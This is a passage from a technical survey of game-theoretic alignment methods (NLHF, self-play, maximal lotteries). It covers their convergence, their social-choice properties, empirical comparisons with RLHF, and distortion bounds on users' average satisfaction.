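
### Making the final policy converge

Much of the later research is about last-iterate convergence. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, sort the algorithms by this property. SPO has guarantees only for the average policy, while newer methods such as INPO, which trains on pairs of responses without estimating win rates, have guarantees for the final policy.

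Most proofs assume the policy is a table of probabilities that the algorithm can set freely. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead studies policies that have parameters, as neural networks do. It proves last-iterate convergence for a simple self-play method equivalent to the online form of IPO, but its analysis suggests that the method can be unstable. The paper addresses this with a proximal point method, which adds a penalty for moving away from a recent snapshot of the policy, solves the resulting easier game, and then updates the snapshot.

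Updating the reference policy can also remove the bias that the KL penalty introduces. With τ at 0.1, the equilibrium for the hundred labellers was 44% A, 32% B and 24% C. Making that policy the new reference and solving the game again gives 53%, 25% and 22%. Further rounds approach 50%, 20% and 30%. However, the penalty then no longer keeps the policy near the original model, which was one reason for having it.

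Other papers study how many comparisons the final policy needs. They measure progress by the duality gap. When there is no penalty, this is the margin by which the best possible opponent beats the policy. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) considers players who learn only from the results of their own choices. After t rounds, the average policy's gap can shrink in proportion to 1/√t, but the best high-probability guarantee for the final policy is 1/t^(1/4). At these rates, cutting the gap tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds for the average policy and 10,000 times as many for the final policy.

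Preference data are more informative than that because they record both responses. The paper proves that seeing the opponent's choice restores the faster rate for the final policy. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) then also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of options, up to logarithmic factors. Both results are for a fixed list of options.

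### Responses the model rarely writes

Self-play can only compare responses that the model produces, so if the reference model almost never writes an excellent answer, training may never find it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which INPO makes no real progress until the number of samples is on the order of exp(1/(4τ)), which is about 12 when τ is 0.1 and about 70 billion when τ is 0.01. A weak penalty (small τ) therefore brings the equilibrium closer to the maximal lottery but can make that equilibrium harder to find.

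Their solution trains a separate explorer policy to write responses that test parts of the game that are poorly covered, and adds a term that keeps the main policy stable. With these changes, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially as τ shrinks. They also used a simplified version to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it did better than the RLHF and NLHF methods they compared it with. The exponential growth is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often ordinary prompts have an excellent answer that the model almost never gives.

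### Errors in the preference model

An equilibrium can depend on a majority of 51%, which the preference model could easily get wrong. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single table of preference probabilities with a set of plausible ones. The opponent chooses both a policy and the table from that set that is worst for the model. Ignoring the penalty, if the set contains the true preferences, the policy will achieve at least the resulting win rate against any opponent.

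Finding the worst table exactly is too hard in general, so the method solves an easier game whose value is never higher than the true game's. The average policy provably converges at a rate of 1/√T. The two games' values differ by at most ρ × γ, where ρ is the size of the set of tables and γ is a setting that must be at least 1/(4τ). With τ at 0.1, this bound is no better than 2.5ρ, and it loosens as the penalty weakens. Developers also have to choose ρ, since a larger value protects against bigger errors but makes the policy more cautious.

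### Finding the lottery when the model answers

A developer can skip training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, which samples N responses to a prompt, compares every pair with a preference model, solves the linear program for those N responses, and draws the answer from the resulting lottery. The method needs only a model's outputs, so it works even when the model's parameters are secret. A second version replaces the linear program with repeated self-play updates and averages the resulting policies, which is easy because each policy is a list of N numbers.

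They prove that the duality gap is at most 3 × ε × C if N is large enough, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C measures how well the samples cover the possible responses. They also show that no method can do fundamentally better. But C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response, so it is astronomically large if the possible responses include all texts. Even if every response had a probability of at least 1%, C could be 100, and the bound would be uninformative unless ε were below a third of a percentage point. The case for using the method in practice therefore rests on experiments rather than on the theorem.

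### Training without pooling data

Vojnović considers organisations that each train on their own preference data and see only one another's current policies. The result depends on what each policy competes against. In one example, a central organisation has 25% of the influence and prefers response 1 to response 2 by 6 reward points. Two others share the remaining 75% and prefer response 2 by 1 point.

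If the opponent is fixed and the organisations keep re-anchoring to one another's policies, the result depends on the sizes of the rewards. Response 1 wins, because 0.25 × 6 is more than 0.75 × 1. If the opponent is also the organisations' current behaviour, as in self-play, the result depends only on win rates, so strength of feeling is discarded even when the organisations know it. The central organisation's preference can then be at most 0.5 above an even split, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 after weighting. The others prefer response 2 with a probability of 0.73, which gives 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, so response 2 wins. Vojnović proves that under self-play the group's combined policy, averaged over rounds, is close to a maximal lottery of their weighted preferences.

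### Markov chains and urns

Koriyama and Liang also propose an alternative to the game. Their method starts with one response and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one and that are likely under the reference model. This produces a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the present state. The policy gives each response a probability equal to the share of time the chain spends there in the long run. The chain converges quickly, and the policy is close to the NLHF equilibrium when a single reward explains most preferences.

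The two can differ greatly when cycles are strong. Suppose the chain weights each replacement by exp((P(new over current) − ½) / τ). With τ at 0.1, the hundred labellers' preferences produce 38% A, 34% B and 29% C. As τ shrinks, the chain almost always moves from A to C to B and back to A, so each response's share approaches a third, however large the margins are. The chain can also give little weight to a Condorcet winner. If one response beats three others 51 to 49, and those three beat each other 75 to 25 in a cycle, a chain with a small τ spends nearly all its time on those three.

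*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes an older process that approximates a maximal lottery without a model of preferences. It uses an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, which becomes that round's decision. The losing ball then gets the winner's label. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears permanently. If the urn is large and random relabelling is rare, the distribution of decisions over time comes close to a maximal lottery. Voters can arrive, leave or change their minds while the process runs. The process needs a fixed list of options and a person for every round, so it suits choosing among a few drafted responses better than training a language model.

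### What the penalty does to the axioms

The properties of maximal lotteries hold exactly only in the game without a penalty. With a penalty, every response that the reference model can give keeps some probability, so the equilibrium can't satisfy Condorcet consistency, Smith consistency or Pareto efficiency exactly. For example, the five people choosing colours all prefer red to green, and a majority prefers blue to either. With τ at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each colour equal probability, the equilibrium is 64% blue, 31% red and 5% green.

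An advantage of losing Condorcet consistency is that the penalised policy changes gradually as support for a response passes 50%, whereas an exact lottery switches completely. For two responses with equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the first a probability of σ((P − ½) / τ), where P is the share of people who prefer it. When τ is 0.1, a response preferred by 51% of people gets a probability of 52.5%. When τ is 0.25, the policy roughly matches the population, so a response preferred by 60% of people gets 60% and one preferred by 80% gets 77%.

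Neutrality also fails, as it does in RLHF. In the Qwen2.5-7B example, where one response began with a probability of 95.6% and another with 4.4%, about 81% of labellers would have to prefer the less likely response for it to overtake the other when τ is 0.1. When τ is 0.01, 53% would be enough.

Protection against clones now depends on the reference model. Suppose labellers find two wordings of an answer equally good. If the reference model splits the answer's original probability between them, the trained model gives the two wordings the same total probability as it would give a single wording. If the reference model gives the second wording extra probability instead, that total rises.

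According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Korkmaz proved that the penalised equilibrium still satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and population consistency, along with weakened forms of Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness. Population consistency is easy to check from the formula. If two groups have the same equilibrium and reference model, their win rates against that equilibrium policy differ by at most a constant, so pooling the groups leaves the policy unchanged. Other types of penalty may not preserve these properties, even if they also produce a unique equilibrium.

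### The cost compared with a reward model

A reward model scores each response once, and developers can reuse the score for as long as they keep the model. A win rate changes whenever the policy does. Comparing all pairs also becomes expensive as the number of samples grows:

| Responses per prompt | Reward scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 |

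Each comparison also takes longer, because the preference model must read two responses. Comparing each response with only a few others saves time but makes the estimate noisier. Swamy and colleagues note that scoring a response requires at least one other sample for the same prompt. In their robot tasks, they avoided the extra sampling by keeping a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts. This doesn't work for language models, because a response to one prompt can't be used to judge a response to another.

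Another drawback of Nash-MD is that sampling from the mixture is slow, because it requires running both the current policy and the reference model for every token of the opponent's response. RLHF also uses the reference model, but only to calculate the KL penalty on finished text, which a model can process much faster than it can generate.

Avoiding a learned model removes one training stage but requires a supply of fresh human judgements. It also makes training more sensitive to careless labels. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some preferences at random, SPO performed about as well as a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because fitting a model averages out some of the errors.

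## What have side-by-side tests against reward model training found?

In several published tests, models trained by game-based methods won more comparisons than models trained on the assumption of a single reward. There is much less evidence that the game-based models represent disagreement better. In most of the tests, an AI judge evaluates one answer per prompt from each model, and several tests take their training preferences from automatic scores, which can't form a Condorcet cycle.

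### Three tests with colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name its favourite colour, and trained copies on the preferences of invented populations, using datasets of 2,048 comparisons each. They trained one copy by RLHF, using a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another by self-play with SPO.

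| Population | RLHF answers | Self-play answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five people ranking red, green and blue | red, almost always | blue, almost always |
| The same five people, without green | blue, almost always | blue, almost always |
| Balanced cycle of three colours | green, always | each colour about a third of the time |

The five people are the same as in the earlier examples. RLHF chose the Borda winner in both versions, while self-play followed the majority. In the balanced cycle, RLHF's choice of green was due to chance in training.

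The first two results are good evidence that a real neural network can behave as the theory predicts, though the conditions were close to ideal. There were only three possible answers, and neither method had a KL penalty. Each pair of colours had about 680 comparisons, so a 60% majority had a sampling error of only about 2 percentage points.

The cycle result is harder to interpret because the two methods had different set-ups. Self-play used the preference shares directly from the dataset, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. Self-play also trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) rather than 4 and had an extra entropy bonus, and 10% of each self-play training batch was colours drawn uniformly at random.

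In a balanced cycle, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third, but so does a strong entropy bonus on its own. RLHF with that bonus would probably have produced a similar distribution, since all three colours have the same Borda score. A cycle with unequal margins would be a better test. With the hundred labellers' preferences, a model that had learned the lottery would answer A far more often than B, whereas a model shaped only by the entropy bonus would give each answer about a third of the time.

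### The first results on text

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summaries when they introduced it in 2023. Zeng, Viano and colleagues report in their 2026 tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, that the judge preferred the NLHF model's summary to the RLHF model's about 60% of the time (a win rate of 0.598).

Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that the policies started from T5X-Large, a model much smaller than current chat models, and that the training data came from human comparisons of summaries. The judge was PaLM 2, a Google language model. In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues used the same data, starting model and judge, and found that online IPO also beat RLHF.

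These experiments showed that game-based training could work on ordinary text. They are now mainly of historical interest because the models and baselines have changed a great deal since.

### Chat models

Nan and colleagues ran the strongest recent comparison, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three methods. XPO is a form of online DPO that adds exploration and relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. INPO is game-based, and DENPO is the simplified version of Nan and colleagues' own game-based method with an explorer policy. They trained with each method for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and repeated each experiment three times.

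The models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of reference answers. The scores are win rates adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard is a similar test with 500 prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
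| INPO, default settings | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default settings | 52.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| INPO, largest steps and weakest penalty | 30.2% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, largest steps and weakest penalty | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% |

With default settings, INPO beat XPO by 5 to 7 percentage points, more than the variation between training runs. But INPO was sensitive to its settings. With the largest steps and the weakest KL penalty, it did worse than the starting model on every measure in every run.

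In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for image generators. They compared their game-based method with online DPO, using five automatic scorers to judge the images. On one set of prompts, images from the game-based version of SDXL, an open image model, beat the original model's images 77.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for online DPO. The game-based version also had the higher average on the other two sets.

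### Training preferences without cycles

The usual argument for game-based training is that it can handle preferences that no reward function can represent. These experiments don't test that argument because of where their training preferences came from.

Nan and colleagues got their preferences from Skywork-Reward, a reward model that gives each response a single score, so the preferences can't form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the game then has the same solution as maximising reward. INPO's lead over XPO must come from something else, such as how it samples responses or updates the policy. For example, XPO drew half of its candidate responses from the starting model, while INPO drew all of them from the model being trained.

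Hu and colleagues generated eight images for each prompt and had the five scorers rank them. The image with the best average rank became the preferred example, and the one with the worst became the rejected one. This is Borda's rule with the scorers as voters. Averaging the ranks removed any cycle among the scorers' preferences before the game-based training began.

Their method also has a setting that controls how much each update stays close to the original model versus the most recent version. If all the weight is on the original model, the method becomes online DPO. An even split worked best in their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model. That suggests the gain came from a better way of making updates, but it isn't evidence about the diversity of people's preferences.

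The same issue affects Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a game-based method. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from its published description in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In their main runs, GPT-4o rated each response against a written list of criteria, and they trained on pairs of responses whose ratings differed by a large enough margin. They describe the practical version of DNO as a form of online DPO that constructs its pairs differently.

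DNO raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. Part of the improvement came from GPT-4o, a stronger model that also wrote one of the candidate responses to each prompt. In separate runs, removing GPT-4o's responses lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, as did each of two other changes.

### The same data with two kinds of model

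Hosseini and colleagues tested the type of preference model separately from the training method. They built a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same base model, Qwen3-4B, using the same HelpSteer2 comparisons. They used each model only to choose among 128 candidate answers that another language model had written, not to train a policy.

An AI judge compared each method's chosen answers with answers that people had preferred. Counting draws as half a win, the win rate was 47% for a randomly chosen candidate, 64% for the candidate with the highest reward, and 68% for a candidate drawn from the maximal lottery of the pairwise model's preferences.

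This comparison is fairer than most, but the paper's main experiments used 100 prompts per dataset. With that many prompts, the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much the lottery itself contributed. In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used one pairwise model to find both the maximal lottery and the Borda winner among 64 candidates:

| Dataset | Random candidate | Borda winner | Maximal lottery |
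|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Choosing the Borda winner achieved about 88 to 96% of the lottery's improvement, mainly because the two rules usually agreed. In 73.8% of the samples checked, the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner, which the lottery always returns. The paper reasonably argues that the lottery could still matter for the other samples, but a benchmark where the rules agree so often can't provide much evidence for either one.

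The experiment suggests that most of the 4-point advantage over the reward model may come from a pairwise model's more accurate judgements rather than from the lottery. This is tentative because the two experiments used different preference models.

In another test, Nash-MD training raised the win rate of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 34% to about 41%, but mostly because losses became draws. Outright wins rose only from 13% to 14%. Sampling from the maximal lottery over 64 answers, with no training, reached a win rate of 50.5%. The Nash-MD result comes from one short training run on a tiny model, so larger models might benefit more.

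### How much disagreement is there to find?

Ahmed and colleagues used PairRM, an AI model that compares two responses at a time, to measure how far the preferences in a summarisation task departed from a single reward. Only 1.4% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each comparison. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model's preference probabilities were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

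Those preferences came from one AI model and contained few cycles, so a reward model could reproduce most of them. If a developer trains on preferences from such a model, any large difference between the two training methods would probably have a cause other than cycles. One model's preferences can't be used to estimate how much people would disagree about the same summaries.

The Borda winner and the maximal lottery can differ even without a cycle, as with the five people choosing colours. A useful benchmark would therefore report how often the two differ, as well as how often cycles occur.

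### Winning comparisons and representing people

A model can achieve a high win rate against fixed answers without representing disagreement. Its win rate is the average of its responses' win rates, so it can get the highest possible score with a single response, the one that wins most often.

Suppose a benchmark uses response C as its reference answer and the hundred labellers as judges. A policy that always answers B wins 75% of the time. The maximal lottery scores 50%, because it ties with each of the three responses. It is designed to avoid losing to any opponent, but a benchmark with a fixed reference measures only how well a policy does against that reference.

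Direct matches between two trained models are closer to the aim of the game, but they have a similar weakness. A single match can't show that no other model would beat the winner. Testing this would require training a new opponent specifically to exploit the winner.

An average can also hide a loss for one group. In the image tests by Hu and colleagues, game-based training raised SDXL's average win rate on one set of prompts from 72% to 77%. Its win rate was higher than online DPO's on four of the five scorers. On the fifth, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, its win rate against the original model was 46%, compared with 47% for online DPO. If each scorer represented a group of people, the average would have risen while the result got slightly worse for a group that already preferred the original model's images.

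Ahmed and colleagues tested a simulated population with varied preferences. One group preferred detailed continuations of film reviews, another short ones, and a third balanced ones. They compared their robust method with a version of Nash-MD under 600 mixes of the three groups. In the main results, the robust policy did at least as well as Nash-MD in 77 to 99% of the mixes. However, this measure counts a tie as a success, so a policy identical to Nash-MD would have scored 100%. The test also had no RLHF baseline.

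Researchers could measure representation directly by sampling many answers to the same prompt and comparing their frequencies with a target based on human judgements, such as a maximal lottery or the first-choice shares. The colour tests measured frequencies this way, but with invented voters and one-word answers. The dataset of Zhang and colleagues would suit a test on ordinary text, since many people judged the same sets of responses.

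### AI judges

An AI judge applies roughly one standard to every answer, so it is a poor substitute for a population whose members want different things. Different judges can also disagree about which method is better. Ahmed and colleagues had three AI judges compare summaries from one of their models with summaries from Nash-MD, and the judges preferred the new model's summaries 71%, 58% and 49% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is less than 2 points, which is too small to explain the spread.

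Judges may also favour models that learned from them. In the DNO experiments, GPT-4o rated the training responses, wrote some of them and judged the results. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite work by Li and colleagues on preference leakage, a judge's tendency to favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. Li and colleagues found an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the answers, and 3 to 9% when the generator and judge were two models from the same family.

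Tsai and colleagues also cite Zheng and colleagues, who achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with a fake model that gave the same specially written reply to every prompt. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a reply by accident, but the result shows that a high score doesn't guarantee useful answers.

### Unequal tuning and different data

Small differences in tuning can decide which method wins. Nan and colleagues reported four settings for each game-based method and one for XPO. DENPO's best result came from the most extreme setting they tried, and with default settings it did slightly worse than INPO on AlpacaEval 2. INPO's lead over XPO is harder to attribute to tuning because it came from the default settings, but XPO might have improved if they had tried more settings for it.

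Tsai and colleagues also trained models with online DPO and with SPPO, another game-based method, tuning only the learning rate. Both methods produced models worse than the starting model. The researchers draw no conclusion about either method, since the runs may have failed only because the settings were wrong. All of their results come from single runs, so they can't estimate how much the scores would vary by chance.

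Comparisons with ordinary DPO are also hard to interpret because DPO usually learns from a fixed dataset, while game-based methods usually generate new responses as they train. Tsai and colleagues cite several studies in which learning from new responses had a large advantage, regardless of the theory behind the method. A game-based method may therefore beat ordinary DPO because it trains on newer data. The comparisons with XPO and online DPO avoid most of this problem, because those baselines also generate new responses.

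The KL penalty also makes comparisons harder. A method that moves further from the starting model can raise its win rate more, but it can also exploit a judge's weaknesses more. The same value of τ doesn't move every method the same distance. DNO, for example, resets its reference model after each round, so the model can keep moving away from where it began. Comparing win rates at equal distances from the starting model would be more informative.

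Reward-based methods can also produce large gains on these benchmarks. SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, above the 34.4% of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Tsai and colleagues cite this result because their own 8-billion-parameter model also beat a 70-billion-parameter one, and they note that beating a larger model doesn't by itself show that an algorithm is better.

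### Use in released models

All four people behind the colour tests were affiliated with Google DeepMind, and the DNO study came from staff at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. But both studies are experiments on publicly available models, so they don't show whether any leading developer has used game-based training for a model it released. The 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues still presents a reward model followed by reinforcement learning as the standard process.

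## Which approach gives users the higher average satisfaction?

If each labeller makes only one comparison, no method can have a better worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction than NLHF. RLHF's guarantee is up to about twice as loose in the simplest setting, and RLHF can do far worse when the responses in the data differ greatly from those the model writes. For some populations, though, RLHF gives higher average satisfaction.

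### Direction without strength

A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, an online essay, illustrates the problem with a robot that buys fruit for Ann. Ann likes only one of apples, bananas and oranges, and the robot assigns each a one-in-three chance of being the one she likes. For the same money it can buy ten apples, ten bananas, ten oranges, or a basket with one of each.

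The basket is better than ten apples if Ann likes bananas or oranges, which has a probability of 2/3. It beats ten bananas and ten oranges equally often, so a maximal lottery over Ann's possible tastes always picks the basket. But the basket gives her only one fruit she likes, while ten of any single fruit give her an average of 10/3.

The same numbers apply to three people who each like a different fruit. Borda also picks the basket for them. Random dictatorship buys ten of one fruit, choosing each fruit a third of the time, which gives the higher average satisfaction of 10/3.

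In this example, everyone always chooses the option they like better, however small the difference. Real labellers are less consistent, and their inconsistency is evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to the other. For example, someone would probably be more likely to choose carelessly between one apple and none than between ten apples and one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model. Each labeller has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses a over b with probability

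σ(η × (u(a) − u(b))).

This is a Bradley–Terry model for one person, so different people can have completely different utilities. The noise parameter η is the same for everyone, and a larger η means more reliable choices. The preference probability P(a over b) is the average of these individual probabilities across the population.

If ten liked fruits have a utility of 1 and one has a utility of 0.1, the model gives these results for the three fruit lovers:

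| η | Chance of choosing the basket over ten apples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 20 | 59% |
| no noise | 67% |

When η is below about 11, ten apples beats the basket. The two people who dislike apples prefer the basket only slightly, so they often choose the apples by mistake, while the apple lover rarely makes a mistake. NLHF then avoids the basket and achieves the highest possible average satisfaction.

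### The guarantee for NLHF

A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is optimal, while a distortion of 2 means that some population would get only half the average utility it could have had.

Gölz and colleagues note that in the classical setting, where choices have no noise, even randomised voting rules have a distortion that grows at least with the square root of the number of candidates, and Borda's distortion is unbounded. When choices are noisy, NLHF's distortion has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of responses.

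The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve is steepest where two utilities are equal, and its slope there is η/4. Let k = σ(η) − ½, which is the slope of the straight line from that point to the curve's end, where the utilities differ by 1. Then for any labeller,

σ(η × (u(a) − u(b))) − ½ ≤ (η/4) × u(a) − k × u(b).

There are two cases to check:

- If the labeller likes a at least as much as b, the curve lies below its tangent, so the left side is at most (η/4) × (u(a) − u(b)). Since k is smaller than η/4, replacing η/4 with k in front of u(b) can only increase this.
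- If the labeller likes b more, the curve lies below the straight line with slope k, so the left side is at most k × (u(a) − u(b)). Replacing k with η/4 in front of u(a) can only increase this.

Applying the same argument with a and b swapped gives a matching lower bound, so the two lines sandwich the curve. Write U for average utility. Averaging the inequality over all labellers gives

P(a over b) − ½ ≤ (η/4) × U(a) − k × U(b).

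Now draw a from the NLHF policy and b from the policy with the highest average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, so the left side is at least zero on average. Therefore

0 ≤ (η/4) × U(NLHF) − k × U(best),

and

U(best) / U(NLHF) ≤ (η/4) / k = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η).

This limit is about 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.53 when η is 5. Gölz and colleagues consider a labeller who picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, which corresponds to an η of about 4.6 and a limit of 2.34. For large η the limit is close to η/2, so the guarantee weakens as labellers become more consistent, because consistent choices give less information about how strongly they prefer one response to another.

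The proof still works if both players in the game must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, provided the best policy is held to the same limit. With a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares the trained policy with the best policy that is no further from the reference model than the trained policy is.

### Why no method can promise more

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per labeller, even with an unlimited number of labellers. They construct a population in which one response is much better than the others on average, but in every pair, each response is chosen half the time.

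Suppose η = 5 and 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. When the special response is compared with another, the small group almost always chooses the special one, while the large group chooses the other response only about 51% of the time. The two effects cancel, so every pair splits evenly.

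The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, while each of the others has about 0.010. The ratio is 2.53, the same as the limit for NLHF. A method that is given only even splits can't distinguish the special response from the others, so it will rarely pick the right one when there are many responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown that responses can't always be ranked by average utility from comparisons alone. The new result quantifies how much average utility can be lost because of this.

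Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser, a response that loses a majority vote against every other response, a probability of at most one divided by the number of responses. The special response would become a Condorcet loser if the large group valued the ordinary responses very slightly more. Asking each labeller several questions could help, because it would show that a few people choose the special response every time, but to do better in this case a method would have to favour a Condorcet loser. Neither RLHF nor NLHF does that, however many questions each labeller answers.

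### How much RLHF can lose

Without a KL penalty, RLHF gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is higher than NLHF's for every η and approaches at least η as η grows. Their upper limit for RLHF is the square of NLHF's. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove another limit of twice NLHF's, which is the tighter of the two when η is above about 3.8. Together these results give the following ranges:

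| η | NLHF | RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.0 to 10.0 |

RLHF does worse because a Borda score measures how a response performs against whatever the labellers happened to compare it with. NLHF has to hold its own against every alternative, including the best one. An example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof, with η at 5, shows the difference:

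| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Response a ties with b and beats c with 50.9% of the vote, while c beats b by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If nearly all the comparisons involve b, c's tiny lead over b gives it the highest Borda score. RLHF then always answers c, while NLHF would answer a, which gives users about 3.4 times as much satisfaction on average.

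RLHF can lose much more average satisfaction if a KL constraint also requires it to stay close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In their example, most people love response c, like a slightly and don't care for b, while a tiny minority loves b and nothing else.

With η at 10, the minority is 0.045% of the population, and the majority values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b lose to c almost every time, but b wins slightly more often than a because its few supporters prefer it so strongly. If labellers compare a and b with c more than 3,000 times as often as they compare a with b, b gets a higher reward than a.

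This matters when the model can rarely answer c. Suppose the reference model splits almost all its probability between a and b, and the KL limit keeps c rare. RLHF then chooses b over a, even though labellers who compared the two directly would choose a 73% of the time. The average utility of a is about 0.1, roughly 220 times that of b, which is 0.00045. NLHF avoids this mistake because its opponent also has to stay close to the reference model, so the result depends on the comparison between a and b.

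Gölz and colleagues also considered data in which the choice of the first response in a pair affects the choice of the second. RLHF's distortion is then unbounded, whatever the value of η.

**The effect of mismatched data.** The exponential example depends on a large mismatch, in which c dominates the comparisons but the reference model hardly ever writes it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this mismatch, rather than disagreement alone, causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, which cuts off extreme reward values before training the policy.

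RLHF's distortion is roughly proportional to η × B in a typical range of penalty strengths. B is an upper bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference model. If some response is 100 times as common in the data as in the reference model's output, B is at least 4.6. When the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant multiple of η, the same order of growth as NLHF's.

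Developers can partly control this mismatch by having labellers compare fresh samples from the reference model instead of an old dataset of other models' responses. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss from a mismatch is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The exponential result is therefore a good reason to check where comparison data came from, but it isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF fails this badly.

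### The price of proportionality

Random dictatorship did well in the fruit example because nobody liked the compromise much. Alipour and Goyal prove that it can do very badly when a good compromise exists, and that the loss grows with the number of responses.

In their example, the population is split into equal groups, each with a different favourite response. Everyone values their own group's favourite at 1, the other groups' favourites at 0, and a shared compromise at, say, 0.9. Always giving the compromise yields an average satisfaction of 0.9. With ten groups and no noise, random dictatorship never gives the compromise, and each user gets their favourite a tenth of the time, for an average of 0.1.

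| Number of groups | Loss factor, no noise | Loss factor, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 90 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 13.6 |

Noise helps at first because many labellers pick the compromise by mistake. It stops helping when there are so many worthless responses that labellers pick one of those instead. With 1,000 groups and η at 5, about 81% of first choices go to a response that the labeller values at 0. NLHF's distortion at the same η is at most 2.53, however many responses there are.

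Always giving the response with the most first choices, a rule called plurality, doesn't solve the problem. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion grows roughly with the number of responses or with e^η, whichever is smaller. Many similar good responses can split the vote and let a response with a small, devoted following win.

A weaker form of proportionality reduces average satisfaction less. If a developer promises each of the ten favourites only half of its share, or 5%, and gives the remaining 50% to the compromise, average utility is 0.5 and the loss factor is 1.8 rather than 9. Promising only a quarter of each share would raise the average to 0.7.

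Kim and colleagues' rule for approximating first-choice shares has a similar effect here. With no noise, the compromise wins 90% of the vote against each favourite, so its cap is 0.9, while each favourite's cap is 0.1. The rule gives the compromise a probability of 47%, and the loss factor is 1.9. With 100 groups, the loss factor is still only about 2. Users are better off in this case because the rule uses only pairwise comparisons, which don't show that nobody ranks the compromise first.

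### Different answers for different groups

All the limits so far apply to a model that gives everyone the same distribution. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider a model that has some information about each user, for example from account settings.

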